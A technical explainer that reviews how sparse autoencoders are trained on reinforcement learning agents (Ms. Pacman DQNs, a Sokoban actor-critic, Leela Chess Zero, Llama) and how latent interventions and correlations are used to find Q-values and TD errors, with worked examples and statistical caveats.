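# Causal interventions on sparse autoencoder features in reinforcement learning agents

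## Value estimates, TD errors and sparse features

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a reward (a number that scores the outcome), and adjusts so that later actions earn more. Many such systems contain a neural network that rates every action the system could take next. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that represents the first one's internal activity as a handful of active features, and a researcher can switch off any of these features while the first network runs. Suppose a network plays the arcade game Space Invaders, and one feature is active whenever only a few aliens are left. A researcher can switch that feature off mid-game to see whether the ratings of "left", "right" and "fire" change, and what happens to the error signal from which the network learns.

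### Rewards, values and the TD error

The state *s* is the situation the agent faces (here the positions of the ship, the aliens and the shots), an action *a* is a move it can make, and the reward *r* is the number it receives after acting, such as points scored. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Later rewards count for less because a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies them once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, ten points two steps later are worth 8.1 points now.

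The Q-value of an action is the expected sum of discounted rewards after taking that action in that state and following the policy from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

For the state value *V(s)*, the policy also chooses the first action, so *V(s)* is the average of the Q-values in that state, weighted by the policy's action probabilities.

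A learner starts with poor estimates of these numbers. It could wait until the game is over and add up what it got, but temporal difference (TD) learning does not wait. After a single step, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the new state gives a fresh estimate to set against the old one, and the gap between the two is the TD error. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, write the error and the update for a learner that always counts on the best next action:

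$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\delta$$

In this Q-learning update, *s′* is the next state and α is the learning rate. Suppose the learner rates "fire" at 2.0, fires, and gets a reward of 1, and the best action in the next state is rated 3.0. With γ = 0.9, the new estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.7, so δ = 1.7. With α = 0.1, the rating of "fire" rises from 2.0 to 2.17. If the same thing happens again and the next state's rating hasn't changed, δ is 1.53, and it keeps shrinking as the rating of "fire" approaches 3.7.

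The TD error δ tracks surprise rather than reward. It is zero when the learner scores a ten-point hit it fully expected, and positive when an unrewarded move leads to an unexpectedly good position.

### Networks that output values

In a small problem, the learner can keep its Q-values in a table. A video game has far too many states for that, so Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, used a neural network to compute the Q-values. Their deep Q-network takes in processed screen images and has one output for each valid action. They trained it on 49 Atari games, with the same architecture and settings for each game. Training minimises the squared TD error.

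This creates a difficulty that the table did not have. The same weights compute the old estimate and the value of the next state, so each update that moves the estimate toward its target also moves the target. Mnih and colleagues dealt with this by means of a target network, a copy of the main network that supplies the value of the next state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) gives the plain recipe: copy the main ("online") network's weights into the target network every τ steps and hold them fixed in between. With θ for the online weights and θ⁻ for the copy, the error becomes

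$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)$$

Mnih and colleagues also stored past steps and trained on random samples of them (experience replay), because consecutive frames of a game are too similar to train on in order.

The training program computes a deep Q-network's TD error, δ, from a reward and the outputs of two networks, the online network and its target copy. The error is therefore not an activation in the online network, and the trained network chooses actions without it. Editing a feature of the online network affects δ through that network's Q-values, but it changes the target term only if the researcher also edits the target network.

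In an actor-critic agent, one output, the actor, gives the policy, and another, the critic, estimates the state value V(s). The TD error becomes δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s) and trains both outputs. It moves the critic's estimate toward the target, and it makes the action just taken more probable if δ is positive and less probable if δ is negative. The actor and critic can share layers or belong to separate networks, which affects what an intervention changes. A deep Q-network normally plays its highest-rated action, so an edit that changes which action is rated highest changes the move. In a trained actor-critic agent, the value output has no part in choosing moves, so an edit confined to the critic's own layers could make the value estimate useless without changing how the agent plays.

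### Why single neurons are hard to read

A single neuron is often active for several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity, so a value estimate or a concept such as "few aliens left" may not have a neuron of its own. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the usual explanation for large language models, which is that the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts have to share neurons. On this view, each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the directions overlap because there are too many to keep at right angles. This overlap is called superposition. Jørgensen and Hansen note that the assumption that concepts are directions is somewhat contested.

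Suppose a layer of two neurons represents concept A as the activation (1, 0), concept B as (0, 1) and concept C as (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron is active for both A and C, so it isn't enough on its own to tell them apart. Reading both neurons helps, but (0.7, 0.7) could still mean either C at full strength or A and B at 0.7 each. If few concepts are present at once, C alone is the better guess, and sparse autoencoders rely on this preference for explanations with fewer active concepts.

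*Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning agents that play Pong with only a few active neurons in one layer, and in some cases just one. Removing the active neurons dropped the score to −21, the worst possible, whether the agent had one or 64 of them. The other neurons in the layer were inert. The experiment intervenes on neurons rather than sparse autoencoder features, and it shows that the agent's play depends on the active neurons but not what they represent. If a single neuron carries everything the agent uses about the ball and the paddles, it cannot represent just one concept.

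### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the concept directions from recorded activations. Let **x** be the activation vector of one layer on one input. An encoder turns it into a vector **f** of latent activations, usually many more than **x** has entries, and a decoder turns **f** back into an approximation of **x**. In the notation of Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, lightly adapted:

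$$\mathbf{f} = \sigma(W_{enc}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{enc}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{dec}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

The function σ is typically a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of **f** is one latent, and the matching column of the decoder matrix is that latent's decoder direction. Each latent adds its direction, multiplied by its activation, to the rebuilt vector, so a latent at zero adds nothing. Because these contributions are summed, a researcher can change one without changing the others. The reconstruction error, **x** − **x̂**, is the part of **x** that the autoencoder fails to rebuild.

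The training loss has one term for reconstruction and one for sparsity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert_1$$

The second term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' absolute activations, and λ sets its weight. In the two-neuron example, representing (0.7, 0.7) as C gives a penalty of 1, while A plus B gives 1.4. Both reconstruct the vector equally well, so the penalty correctly favors C.

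The penalty also makes active latents too weak. If a single latent with a direction of length 1 has to rebuild an activation of size *x*, the loss is (x − f)² + λf. This is smallest at f = x − λ/2, so the latent is λ/2 too weak whenever it is active. Demircan and colleagues print a loss with the L1 norm squared, so an extra unit of activity adds more to the penalty when total activity is already high. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the plain norm on an agent's policy embeddings and adds a third term, which rewards latents from which a linear readout can predict the agent's action scores.

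Top-k autoencoders drop the penalty and impose sparsity directly. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), which analyses robot policies, keeps the *k* largest encoder outputs for each input and sets the rest to zero. *SAEPO* (2026), which uses latents to assign credit to single tokens during policy optimization, uses a variant called BatchTopK. This variant keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one.

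Both families can produce dead latents, which stay at zero on all or nearly all inputs. A latent that is never active, or never among the top *k*, contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so ordinary training does nothing to make it useful. *Beyond Task Success* counters this with an auxiliary loss that trains inactive or underused latents on the remaining reconstruction error. An intervention that switches off a dead latent changes nothing, and the null result provides no information about the network.

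### Correlation and intervention

Even if training has gone well, a latent that rises and falls with the Q-value of "fire" over thousands of frames may not be the network's value estimate. It might track something that accompanies high value, such as the number of shots on the screen, or it might track value in a form that later layers don't use. The training objective can also create some of the correlation. In the GOHR work, for example, the loss rewards latents for predicting action scores, so some correlation with actions is there by design.

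A weak correlation between a latent and the value estimate can also mislead. Mnih and colleagues found that their Space Invaders network predicts high state values when the screen is full of aliens, lower values when it is partly cleared, and high values again when it is nearly cleared, because clearing it brings a new screen full of targets. A latent that counted aliens could be essential to that estimate and still show almost no linear correlation with it.

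Chanin and colleagues studied a case in the language model Gemma-2-2B where the latent that best matched a concept was the wrong one. The concept was "this word starts with S", and the latent matched it with an F1 score of 0.81 (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect). On the word "short", however, that latent stayed at zero, although the model could still name the first letter. The researchers then set latents to zero one by one and measured the effect on the model's answer. A latent for the word "short" itself had by far the largest effect. Its alignment with the "starts with S" direction was only about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was roughly five times as active, which made up the difference. When they removed the "starts with S" component from this latent before setting it to zero, the effect vanished.

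They call this feature absorption and trace it to the sparsity term. The word "short" always starts with S, so the autoencoder can activate one fewer latent by folding the general "starts with S" direction into the latent for "short". In a toy model with four artificial features, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another. The toy model isn't specific to words, and game states nest in the same way (every nearly cleared screen is also a high-value screen). A latent that matches value across most of a game could therefore well be zero in some of the states where value is highest. This is an extrapolation, but it is a reason to distrust a good match on its own.

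An intervention avoids the problem by holding everything else fixed. The researcher runs the same network on the same input twice, changing the latent in only one run, so any difference in the output comes from that change. For this reason, Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering a model through its latents as "a causal experiment".

The difference is harder to interpret. Pushing any activation far from its usual range can disrupt a network, so a drop in score after an edit might reflect general damage. To check for this, researchers edit a control latent in the same way; Demircan and colleagues chose the latent with the lowest correlation to the TD error. The result also depends on how the edit handles the reconstruction error, since replacing an activation with its reconstruction changes the network even if no latent is edited. An edit with no effect is also ambiguous, because a second latent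 may carry the same information, as the "short" latent did.

### Three kinds of system

Where Q-values and TD errors come from depends on the system, and so does the meaning of an edit that changes them.

Networks trained by reinforcement learning include any language model whose weights have been changed by reward. Deep Q-networks output Q-values and actor-critic agents output state values, so a researcher can read an edit's effect on these values directly from the output and compute the TD error by formula. Some other agents output only a policy.

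Other language models learn from rewards in the prompt. Demircan and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B, a model trained to predict the next token, a record of choices and the points that followed, and its later choices improved with no change to its weights. Llama has no value output, and no training program computes a TD error for it while it plays, so the Q-values and TD errors in the analysis come from a reference Q-learner, a separate and much simpler model. If a latent in Llama matches the TD error, it matches a quantity calculated outside Llama. The evidence that Llama computes something similar has to come from editing the latent and observing how Llama's choices and later activations change.

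Robot policies mostly learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, which does not require a reward. Many output only movements, so they have no Q-value for researchers to track when they edit a latent. The edit can still change how the arm moves and how often it completes the task, but measuring its effect on a Q-value would require training a separate value estimator on the robot's experience.

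## Training sparse autoencoders on reinforcement learning networks

To train a sparse autoencoder on an agent, a researcher freezes the agent's weights, lets it play, and records the activations of one layer. The researcher then chooses how many latents the autoencoder will have and how many can be active at once, trains it on the recorded activations, and checks how well it reconstructs activations from games outside the training data. This procedure comes from work on language models, and every step is different for game-playing networks, starting with the data.

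### Data from the agent's own play

An agent's activations depend on its policy, which determines the states it reaches, whereas a language model's activations can be collected from a practically unlimited supply of text chosen by the researcher. DuPlessie's *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models* (2024) describes an extreme case, a deep Q-network trained on the Atari game Ms. Pacman, where the ghosts' movements depend only on what the player does. A frozen network therefore plays the same game every time and scores 2,130 points. To get some variety, DuPlessie forced the network to repeat its previous action 25% of the time and recorded 20,000 games, with an average score of 2,227. The recordings contain none of the fully random moves from the training phase, which keeps them close to how the network normally plays.

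Because consecutive frames are similar, 100,000 of them contain much less information than 100,000 unrelated sentences. DuPlessie's network chooses an action only on every fifth frame, which reduces the repetition but doesn't remove it. Robot data can also be scarce. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) trains an autoencoder with 2,048 latents, 64 of them active at a time, on 500 runs of a robot policy. Researchers sometimes choose narrow data deliberately, as Demircan and colleagues did when they trained task-specific autoencoders for Llama.

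The autoencoder may also reconstruct activations poorly in situations that the policy never reached while the training data was being collected. For example, ablating a latent might send the player down a corridor it never enters in the recorded games, where the layer's activations may be unlike any in the training data. Reconstruction is therefore worth measuring again on games played after an edit.

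### Dictionary size, sparsity and reconstruction

DuPlessie's autoencoder has 2,048 latents for a layer of 512 neurons, and a top-k rule keeps 50 of them active on each frame. Four latents per neuron is at the low end of the usual range, which DuPlessie gives as 4 to 256.

Other game-playing networks have much narrower layers. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied an actor-critic reinforcement learning agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The layers they analysed have only 32 channels at each square of the board. They tried autoencoders with 16, 32 and 64 latents per channel (512 to 2,048 in all), with 4, 8, 12 or 16 active at once. In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) used 2,048 latents, of which 73 were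 active on average, for 256-dimensional activations from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program whose network learned by playing against itself.

The number of active latents needs particular care in a narrow layer. Eight active latents for 32 channels is 25% of the layer's width, and 73 for 256 dimensions is 29%, compared with about 10% in the Ms. Pacman network. If as many latents can be active as the layer has dimensions, the autoencoder can reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each neuron one latent for positive values and one for negative values, but those latents would be no easier to interpret than the neurons.

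Training can reduce an autoencoder's L1 penalty without making its activations sparser. Halving a latent's activation and doubling the length of its decoder direction leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves that latent's penalty. Poupart prevents this by multiplying each activation in the penalty by the length of the latent's decoder direction.

The usual measure of reconstruction is R², the share of the activations' variance that the autoencoder reproduces. Taufeeque and colleagues kept autoencoders with an R² above 0.90 and looked for interpretable latents among them by inspecting them manually. Poupart's reached 0.81. But an autoencoder can have a very high R² and still lose the quantity under study. If the positions of the ghosts account for 98% of a layer's variance and the value estimate for 2%, an autoencoder that reproduces everything except the value estimate has an R² of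 0.98. A more direct check is to feed the reconstruction into the rest of the network and test whether the Q-values and the game score are preserved.

### Activations with a position on the board

A convolutional layer computes the same channels at every position, so its output is a grid, which has 10 × 10 squares in the Sokoban agent. Taufeeque and colleagues treated each square as a separate example for the autoencoder, so one frame supplies 100 examples. Each latent then produces a map of where on the board it is active, which makes a latent for "there is a target here" easy to recognise. Flattening the grid into a single vector of 3,200 numbers instead lets a latent represent a pattern spread across the board, but the autoencoder then has to learn the same local pattern separately for each place where it can occur, from a hundredth as many examples.

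Value estimates are much harder to predict from the activations at a single square than from those of the whole grid. Taufeeque and colleagues trained linear probes, which are linear models that take activations as input, to predict the critic's output. Probes on the whole grid explained 97.7% to 99.7% of its variance, depending on the layer, while probes on single squares explained only 41.0% to 79.2%. Probes on activations averaged over all squares explained 95.2% to 99.5%.

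Taufeeque and colleagues think the whole-grid probes are probably counting, indirectly, the squares the agent will step on. The agent loses 0.1 points with each step, so the value depends almost entirely on how many steps remain. If they are right, value in this network is something like a sum over the board, and a latent trained on single squares holds only one square's share. A researcher would probably have to edit that latent at many squares at once to change the value estimate noticeably.

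### Choosing the layer

In the Sokoban agent, the actor and critic share everything except their final linear layers. Leela's network has one trunk that feeds three outputs: the next move, the chances of a win, draw or loss, and the number of moves left. An edit in a shared trunk can both lower the value estimate and worsen play without one causing the other, because the same latent may feed both outputs separately.

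Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, compared agents whose actor and critic share a representation with agents whose actor and critic each learn their own. They trained no sparse autoencoders, but estimated mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. The table below gives the change in mutual information relative to the shared representation for PPO, a widely used actor-critic algorithm, on Procgen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels.

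| What the representation carries information about | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which level the agent is playing | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two consecutive states | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two states are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

They explain the split with an imaginary agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The agent only needs to know whether to accept or reject the part in front of it to act well, but it needs to know how many parts are still to come to predict value. The number of remaining parts depends on the level and doesn't affect the current decision.

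The critic is therefore the natural place to look for latents that track value, and the actor for latents that track actions. However, the separate actor also carried 37% more information about value, although it isn't trained to predict value. Garcin and colleagues attribute this to the data. The critic's estimates influence the policy updates, and the policy comes to visit states whose images contain more information about value. The fraction of this information that the actor extracts did not change significantly. A latent in a separate actor might thus correlate with value only because the images do. Ablating it can't change the critic's estimate for the current frame, because the two networks aren't connected, but it can change which states the agent reaches next.

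The last hidden layer of a deep Q-network makes the arithmetic easiest. In the Ms. Pacman network, only a linear map separates this layer from the nine Q-values, one for each joystick position. A latent with activation *f* and decoder direction **d** therefore contributes

$$\Delta Q = f \, W_{out}\,\mathbf{d}$$

to the Q-values, where *W*<sub>out</sub> is the weight matrix of the output layer. The vector *W*<sub>out</sub>**d** is the same on every frame, so DuPlessie could calculate a latent's effect from the weights alone. At earlier layers the effect changes from frame to frame, because nonlinear functions lie in between.

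The drawback is that the nine Q-values depend on at most nine directions in the 512-dimensional layer, so a latent whose decoder direction is at right angles to all nine has no effect on them, however active it is. The latents that DuPlessie found suggest that the layer, though close to the output, still represents the reasons for choosing an action and not only conclusions such as "up is good".

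### Latents in the Ms. Pacman networks

The network in the 2024 report is small, with fewer than 880,000 parameters. One of its latents, number 55, is active on 1.05% of frames, when the player is travelling left along the bottom of the screen. It pushes the network toward moving up or continuing left rather than turning back. Another, number 1410, is active on 2.39% of frames, when the player is losing its last life anywhere on the screen. It pushes the network toward "up" and "right", but the game ignores the joystick at that point.

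DuPlessie concludes that the network learned the concept "losing the last life" even though it brings no benefit in training. The claim that it brings no benefit seems too strong for a deep Q-network. The agent can't score any more points after losing its last life, so the correct Q-value of every action is zero, and a network that recognises the situation will have smaller TD errors. Latent 1410 may well be part of the value estimate, but DuPlessie did not test this.

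About 80% of the 2,048 latents were dead in 1,000 test games. In *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness*, DuPlessie (2026) repeated the exercise with 24 networks of the same design, whose average scores ranged from 358 to 2,411. Between 70% and 85% of the latents were dead in 2,500 test games. DuPlessie cites earlier work in which 10% to 50% of latents were dead or almost dead. Seventeen of the 24 autoencoders had fewer live latents than the layer's 512 neurons.

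With a top-k rule, dead latents make the live ones activate more often. Fifty latents have to be active on every frame, so if only 20% of the 2,048 are live, the average live latent is active on about 12% of frames. DuPlessie considers latents unlikely to be interpretable if they are active on more than roughly 10% of inputs, though many of the live ones are below that threshold.

It is unclear why so many latents are dead. DuPlessie does not report using an auxiliary loss to revive them, so some may be dead only because of how they were trained. DuPlessie suggests instead that the task may not need more features, and that the best networks have close to the "true" number. As evidence, DuPlessie fits a curve to the 24 networks, in which the weakest players tend to have very few or very many live latents and the best players a moderate number. The fit is statistically significant (p = 0.0146),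 but it accounts for only a third of the variation in score (R² = 0.332, adjusted R² = 0.268).

The comparison is also confounded because each autoencoder was trained on its own network's games. A network that dies early reaches fewer kinds of situation, which could leave more latents dead regardless of which concepts the network has. Running all 24 networks on the same set of frames and training the autoencoders on the resulting activations would help separate the effect of limited game coverage from differences in the networks' concepts.

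Latent 63 does not fit well with the idea that the dictionary had room to spare. It is active on 0.56% of frames, both when the player is heading for the power-up in the top-right corner and when turning left would mean missing an edible ghost there. DuPlessie does not explain why the autoencoder put these two distinct situations into one latent while well over a thousand others were unused.

DuPlessie did not edit any latents in the 2024 report. The 2026 paper shows how ablating two latents, 748 and 63, changes the nine action values on selected frames. Latent 748 is most active when the player leaves the bottom-right corner after picking up a power-up, and ablating it raises the values of "down" and "right". DuPlessie did not measure TD errors or let a network keep playing with a latent ablated, so the effect of these latents on the score is unknown.

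### When single channels are already readable

In the Sokoban study, Taufeeque and colleagues found latents for concepts such as "target", "solved target" and "the agent will move up next". They also checked how well the network's own channels matched the same concepts, a comparison the Ms. Pacman papers lack. For every interpretable latent they identified, a channel matched the concept about as well or better. On the action concepts, the latents' F1 scores were on average 5.9% lower than the channels'. A latent scored higher only for "target", by 98.0 to 97.8.

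The latents did worse than the channels mainly because they missed cases. When the latent for "left" was active, it was right 96.1% of the time, compared with 85.5% for the channel. But it was active on only 63.2% of the frames where the agent was about to move left, compared with 84.6% for the channel. Feature absorption, in which more specific latents activate in place of the general one in some cases, would produce this pattern, but Taufeeque and colleagues did not test for it.

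The autoencoder therefore offered little beyond what the channels already provided for the concepts it recovered in this network. Researchers can intervene on the channels directly, as later work on Sokoban path channels does. Linear probes that combined all the channels also did no better than the best single channels, which suggests that the network keeps these concepts in separate channels rather than in superposition. This is perhaps not surprising, since the network has 32 channels and the game has only walls, boxes, targets and a player.

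A sparse autoencoder is worth training when the researcher doesn't know in advance which concepts to look for and single neurons mix several of them. For a known concept with labels, a linear probe is simpler. Value is the clearest example, because the critic's output provides a label for every frame. Scoring each neuron against the same labels as the latents also takes little work, and is worth doing before relying on the autoencoder. DuPlessie assumes that neurons in the Ms. Pacman networks do not correspond to single features. This is plausible, but most of the networks have fewer live latents than neurons, so it is worth comparing the two directly.

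### Objectives that shape the latents

Some researchers change the training objective so that the autoencoder finds latents of a particular kind. Poupart wanted latents that represent plans in chess. From a starting position, the method follows one line of play that Leela's network rates as best and others that it rates as worse. The autoencoder receives the activations for the starting position together with those for a later position from one of the lines. Poupart divides the latents into a common group **c** and a differentiating group **d**, and adds this term to the loss:

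$$\mathcal{L}_{contrast} = \lVert \mathbf{c}^+ - \mathbf{c}^- \rVert_1 + \lVert \mathbf{d}^+ \odot \mathbf{d}^- \rVert_1$$

The plus sign marks the better line, the minus sign marks the worse one, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The first part pushes the common latents toward the same activation on both lines, so that they represent what the lines share, especially the starting position. The second part is zero only if no differentiating latent is active on both lines. Another loss term trains a linear probe to distinguish better lines from worse ones using the differentiating latents.

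The second part of the loss is a problem for studying value. Two lines of play both have a value, one higher than the other, so a single latent whose activation rises smoothly with value would be active on both, which the loss penalises. The loss therefore favours splitting value into one latent for good positions and another for bad ones, even if the network represents it along a single direction. The probe's loss also favours latents that predict which line is better, which builds in some correlation with quality of play.

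The correlation was weak. A probe on the differentiating latents reached an F1 score of 0.566, and one on the common latents reached 0.537 (Poupart writes that the common latents scored higher, but the table shows the reverse). Guessing would give about 0.5 if both kinds of line are equally frequent. Poupart identified latents that seem to represent rook threats and the protection of pieces, but others were active mostly on one square or one line of play. Poupart based these interpretations on the positions where the latents were most active, and did not edit any latents.

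The extra term in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* is the one that rewards latents for predicting the agent's action scores. In the Game of Hidden Rules, the agent has to clear nine objects from a board by putting each into the right one of four buckets. One of two hidden rules determines which shape goes where, and the agent has to find out by trying. The agent is a six-layer Transformer that first learned from example moves and then from rewards, with an actor-critic algorithm. The loss for its autoencoder is

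$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{\mathbf{h}} - \mathbf{h} \rVert_2^2 + \beta \lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_1 + \alpha \lVert G(\mathbf{z}) - \boldsymbol{\ell} \rVert_2^2$$

where **h** is the agent's activation, **z** the latents, *G* the linear readout and **ℓ** the agent's action scores, with α = 0.1.

Some latents match recognisable strategies. One is active at the start of an episode when the agent puts a circle into bucket 1, which succeeds about half the time because it is right under one rule and wrong under the other. To measure the match more broadly, the study selected, for each concept, the latents for which the concept applied at least 80% of the time they were active. At least one selected latent was active on every decision where the concept applied for the chosen bucket, and on 78.5% of such decisions for the chosen shape. However, when any of the selected bucket latents was active,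 the agent had chosen the bucket in question only 51.3% of the time, because each latent added its own false positives.

The bucket is also part of the action, so the extra term directly favours latents that predict it. The shape affects the action scores only indirectly, through the position of the object that the agent picks. The better recall for buckets is what one would expect if the extra term accounted for part of the match. *G* is also not the agent's own output layer. The study analysed saved activations after the games were over and did not edit any latents to test whether the agent uses the information that *G* uses. Training the same autoencoder with α = 0 would show how much of the match depends on the extra term.

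## Matching latents to Q-values and TD errors

An autoencoder can have thousands of latents, and ablating each one over full games takes a long time. Researchers therefore usually start by shortlisting latents whose activations correlate with the quantity they are studying, such as the Q-value or TD error. These correlations are quick to compute, but they can easily pick out latents that have nothing to do with value.

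### From activations to a shortlist

The researcher first chooses a target series with one number per decision. For a deep Q-network, the target can be the network's own Q-values or the TD errors calculated from them. For Llama, Demircan and colleagues took Q-values and TD errors from their reference Q-learner, which they ran on the same choices and rewards with a discount factor of 0.99.

The Q-values of different actions in a state tend to rise and fall together, because a good position raises the expected return whatever the next move. A latent that correlates with the Q-value of "fire" may therefore only track how good the position is. Subtracting the state's average Q-value leaves the part specific to firing, which is a useful additional target.

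Each target value must be paired with an activation that could contain it. Demircan and colleagues recorded Llama's activations at the word just before each action, such as "pick" in "You pick left". By that point Llama has processed the previous reward and the current state, so it could represent the TD error of the step it has just finished, but not of the step it is about to take, whose reward is still to come. Shifting the target by one step in either direction is an easy way to check this pairing. If a latent matches the TD error just as well before the reward arrives, the reward can't be the cause of the match.

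The usual measure of the match is Pearson's correlation, written ρ here because *r* already stands for the reward:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (f_t - \bar f)(y_t - \bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (f_t - \bar f)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (y_t - \bar y)^2}}$$

Here *f<sub>t</sub>* is the latent's activation at step *t*, *y<sub>t</sub>* is the target, and the bars mark averages. Suppose a learner has only one action and each episode ends after it, so the TD error is the reward minus the old estimate. The first estimate is 2 and the learning rate is 0.5.

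| Step | Reward | Old estimate | TD error | Latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | −4 | 0 |

The latent averages 1 and the TD error averages 0, so the numerator is 2×4 + 1×2 + (−1)×0 + (−1)×(−2) + (−1)×(−4) = 16. The denominator is √8 × √40 ≈ 17.9, which gives ρ = 0.89.

That looks like a good match, but the same latent also correlates at 0.69 with the reward and at −0.87 with the old estimate. The formula for the TD error provides a stricter check. A latent that carries the error should rise with the reward and fall with the old estimate, each with the other held fixed. A regression on both gives +0.26 per point of reward and −0.83 per point of old estimate. The signs are right, but five steps are far too few to draw a conclusion.

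The latent in the table also stays at zero while the error falls from 0 to −4, because a latent with a ReLU can't go negative. This limits how strongly it can correlate with the error. If TD errors follow a bell curve around zero, a latent that copies every positive error and is zero otherwise reaches only ρ = 0.86. A separate latent may track the negative errors, so strong negative correlations are worth checking too.

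The researcher repeats the calculation for every latent and keeps the highest value in each layer. Demircan and colleagues did this for all 80 of Llama's blocks (its layers), and the best TD latent in their two-step choice game reached 0.58. They then ran the same search for rival signals:

- the values and errors of a "myopic" learner, which has a discount factor of 0 and so cares only about the immediate reward
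- the values and errors of a Q-learner that received random rewards for the same actions
- the values of a look-up model, which favors whatever action it took in that state in its best episode so far
- in a task without rewards, the surprise at each new observation, given how often it had followed the last one

Each rival signal gets its best latent from the same pool, so the size of the search doesn't favor any of them. But a signal that changes more slowly than the others has an advantage, because it is more likely to match a latent by chance.

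### Why a Q-network may hold no TD error

A feedforward Q-network's activations at step *t* depend only on the current state. The TD error for that step also depends on the reward and the next state, which the network has not received yet. The most that a latent can follow is the predictable part of the error, which is its average in each state. This limits the correlation:

$$|\rho| \le \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\delta \mid s]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(\delta)}}$$

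If predictable differences between states account for 4% of the variance of the TD error, no latent can have a correlation above 0.2 with the TD error.

Training also tends to remove the predictable part of the TD error, because the updates keep raising the estimate for any state that the network consistently underestimates. With a squared-error loss, the output weights settle only when the TD error for each action is uncorrelated with every neuron in the last hidden layer over the training data. The error is then also uncorrelated with every weighted sum of those neurons. Latents can still correlate with the error, because the encoder sets many of them to zero and so they are not plain weighted sums.

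A latent in a Q-network that tracks the TD error therefore marks states where the network's estimates are still consistently wrong, perhaps because the agent rarely reached those states in training. Such states may be common in a deterministic game like DuPlessie's Ms. Pacman, where any remaining TD error is predictable in principle.

One step later the reward has arrived, but a feedforward network doesn't retain its old estimate and usually doesn't receive the reward as an input. It might reconstruct some of this information if its input includes several recent frames or the on-screen score, though training it to output Q-values does little to encourage this.

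A recurrent agent can carry its old estimate forward and compare it with what follows, provided that it receives the reward or can infer it. A prompted language model can do the same because the rewards are part of the text. In these systems, a TD latent could reflect an error that the system itself computes. Q-values are a simpler target because a Q-network has to compute them from the current state to output them.

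### The best of many latents

With 100 independent decisions, two unrelated series typically have a correlation of around 0.1, positive or negative. The strongest of 2,048 such correlations will be about 0.35. For the two-step game, Demircan and colleagues used autoencoders with 16,384 latents per block, but by their count only a few dozen per block varied, so they were effectively searching far fewer than 16,384.

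The simplest fix is to choose the latent using some runs and report its correlation on others. Splitting a single run into odd and even steps is not enough, because neighboring steps are too similar.

Settings chosen to improve the match also need to be tested on held-out runs. In the two-step game, Demircan and colleagues averaged the reference learner's TD error over the last four transitions because this gave a good fit to both Llama's behavior and its representations. The correlation is supposed to test the fit to the representations, so choosing the average partly for that fit may have inflated it.

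Averaging has a further cost. Two neighboring averages share three of their four transitions, so they would correlate at 0.75 even if the single errors were independent. Pearson's ρ is well defined for such series, but the usual significance tests assume independent observations, as *statistical suggestions for mech interp research and beyond* points out for work on interpretability. If each value in a series correlates with the one before it at φ₁ for the latent and φ₂ for the target, then *n* steps are worth roughly

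$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = n\,\frac{1 - \varphi_1\varphi_2}{1 + \varphi_1\varphi_2}$$

independent ones. At 0.9 for both, a run of 60 steps is worth about six.

### The dispute over action-value neurons

Neuroscientists have argued about this problem in the striatum, a brain region where many studies had reported neurons that represent action values. The studies typically fitted a Q-learning model to an animal's choices, then tested whether each neuron's firing followed the model's Q-values, much as researchers now compare latents with a reference Q-learner.

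*Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) applied the standard test to simulated data. A simulated animal chose between two actions whose chances of reward changed over four blocks of trials, for example from 10% and 50% to 90% and 50%. Its Q-values were paired with 20,000 artificial neurons whose firing rates drifted at random, independently of the task. The test classified 42% of these neurons as action-value neurons, compared with just under 10% expected by chance. It also classified 42% of the neurons that did represent an action value as action-value neurons, so passing the test did not help distinguish the two kinds.

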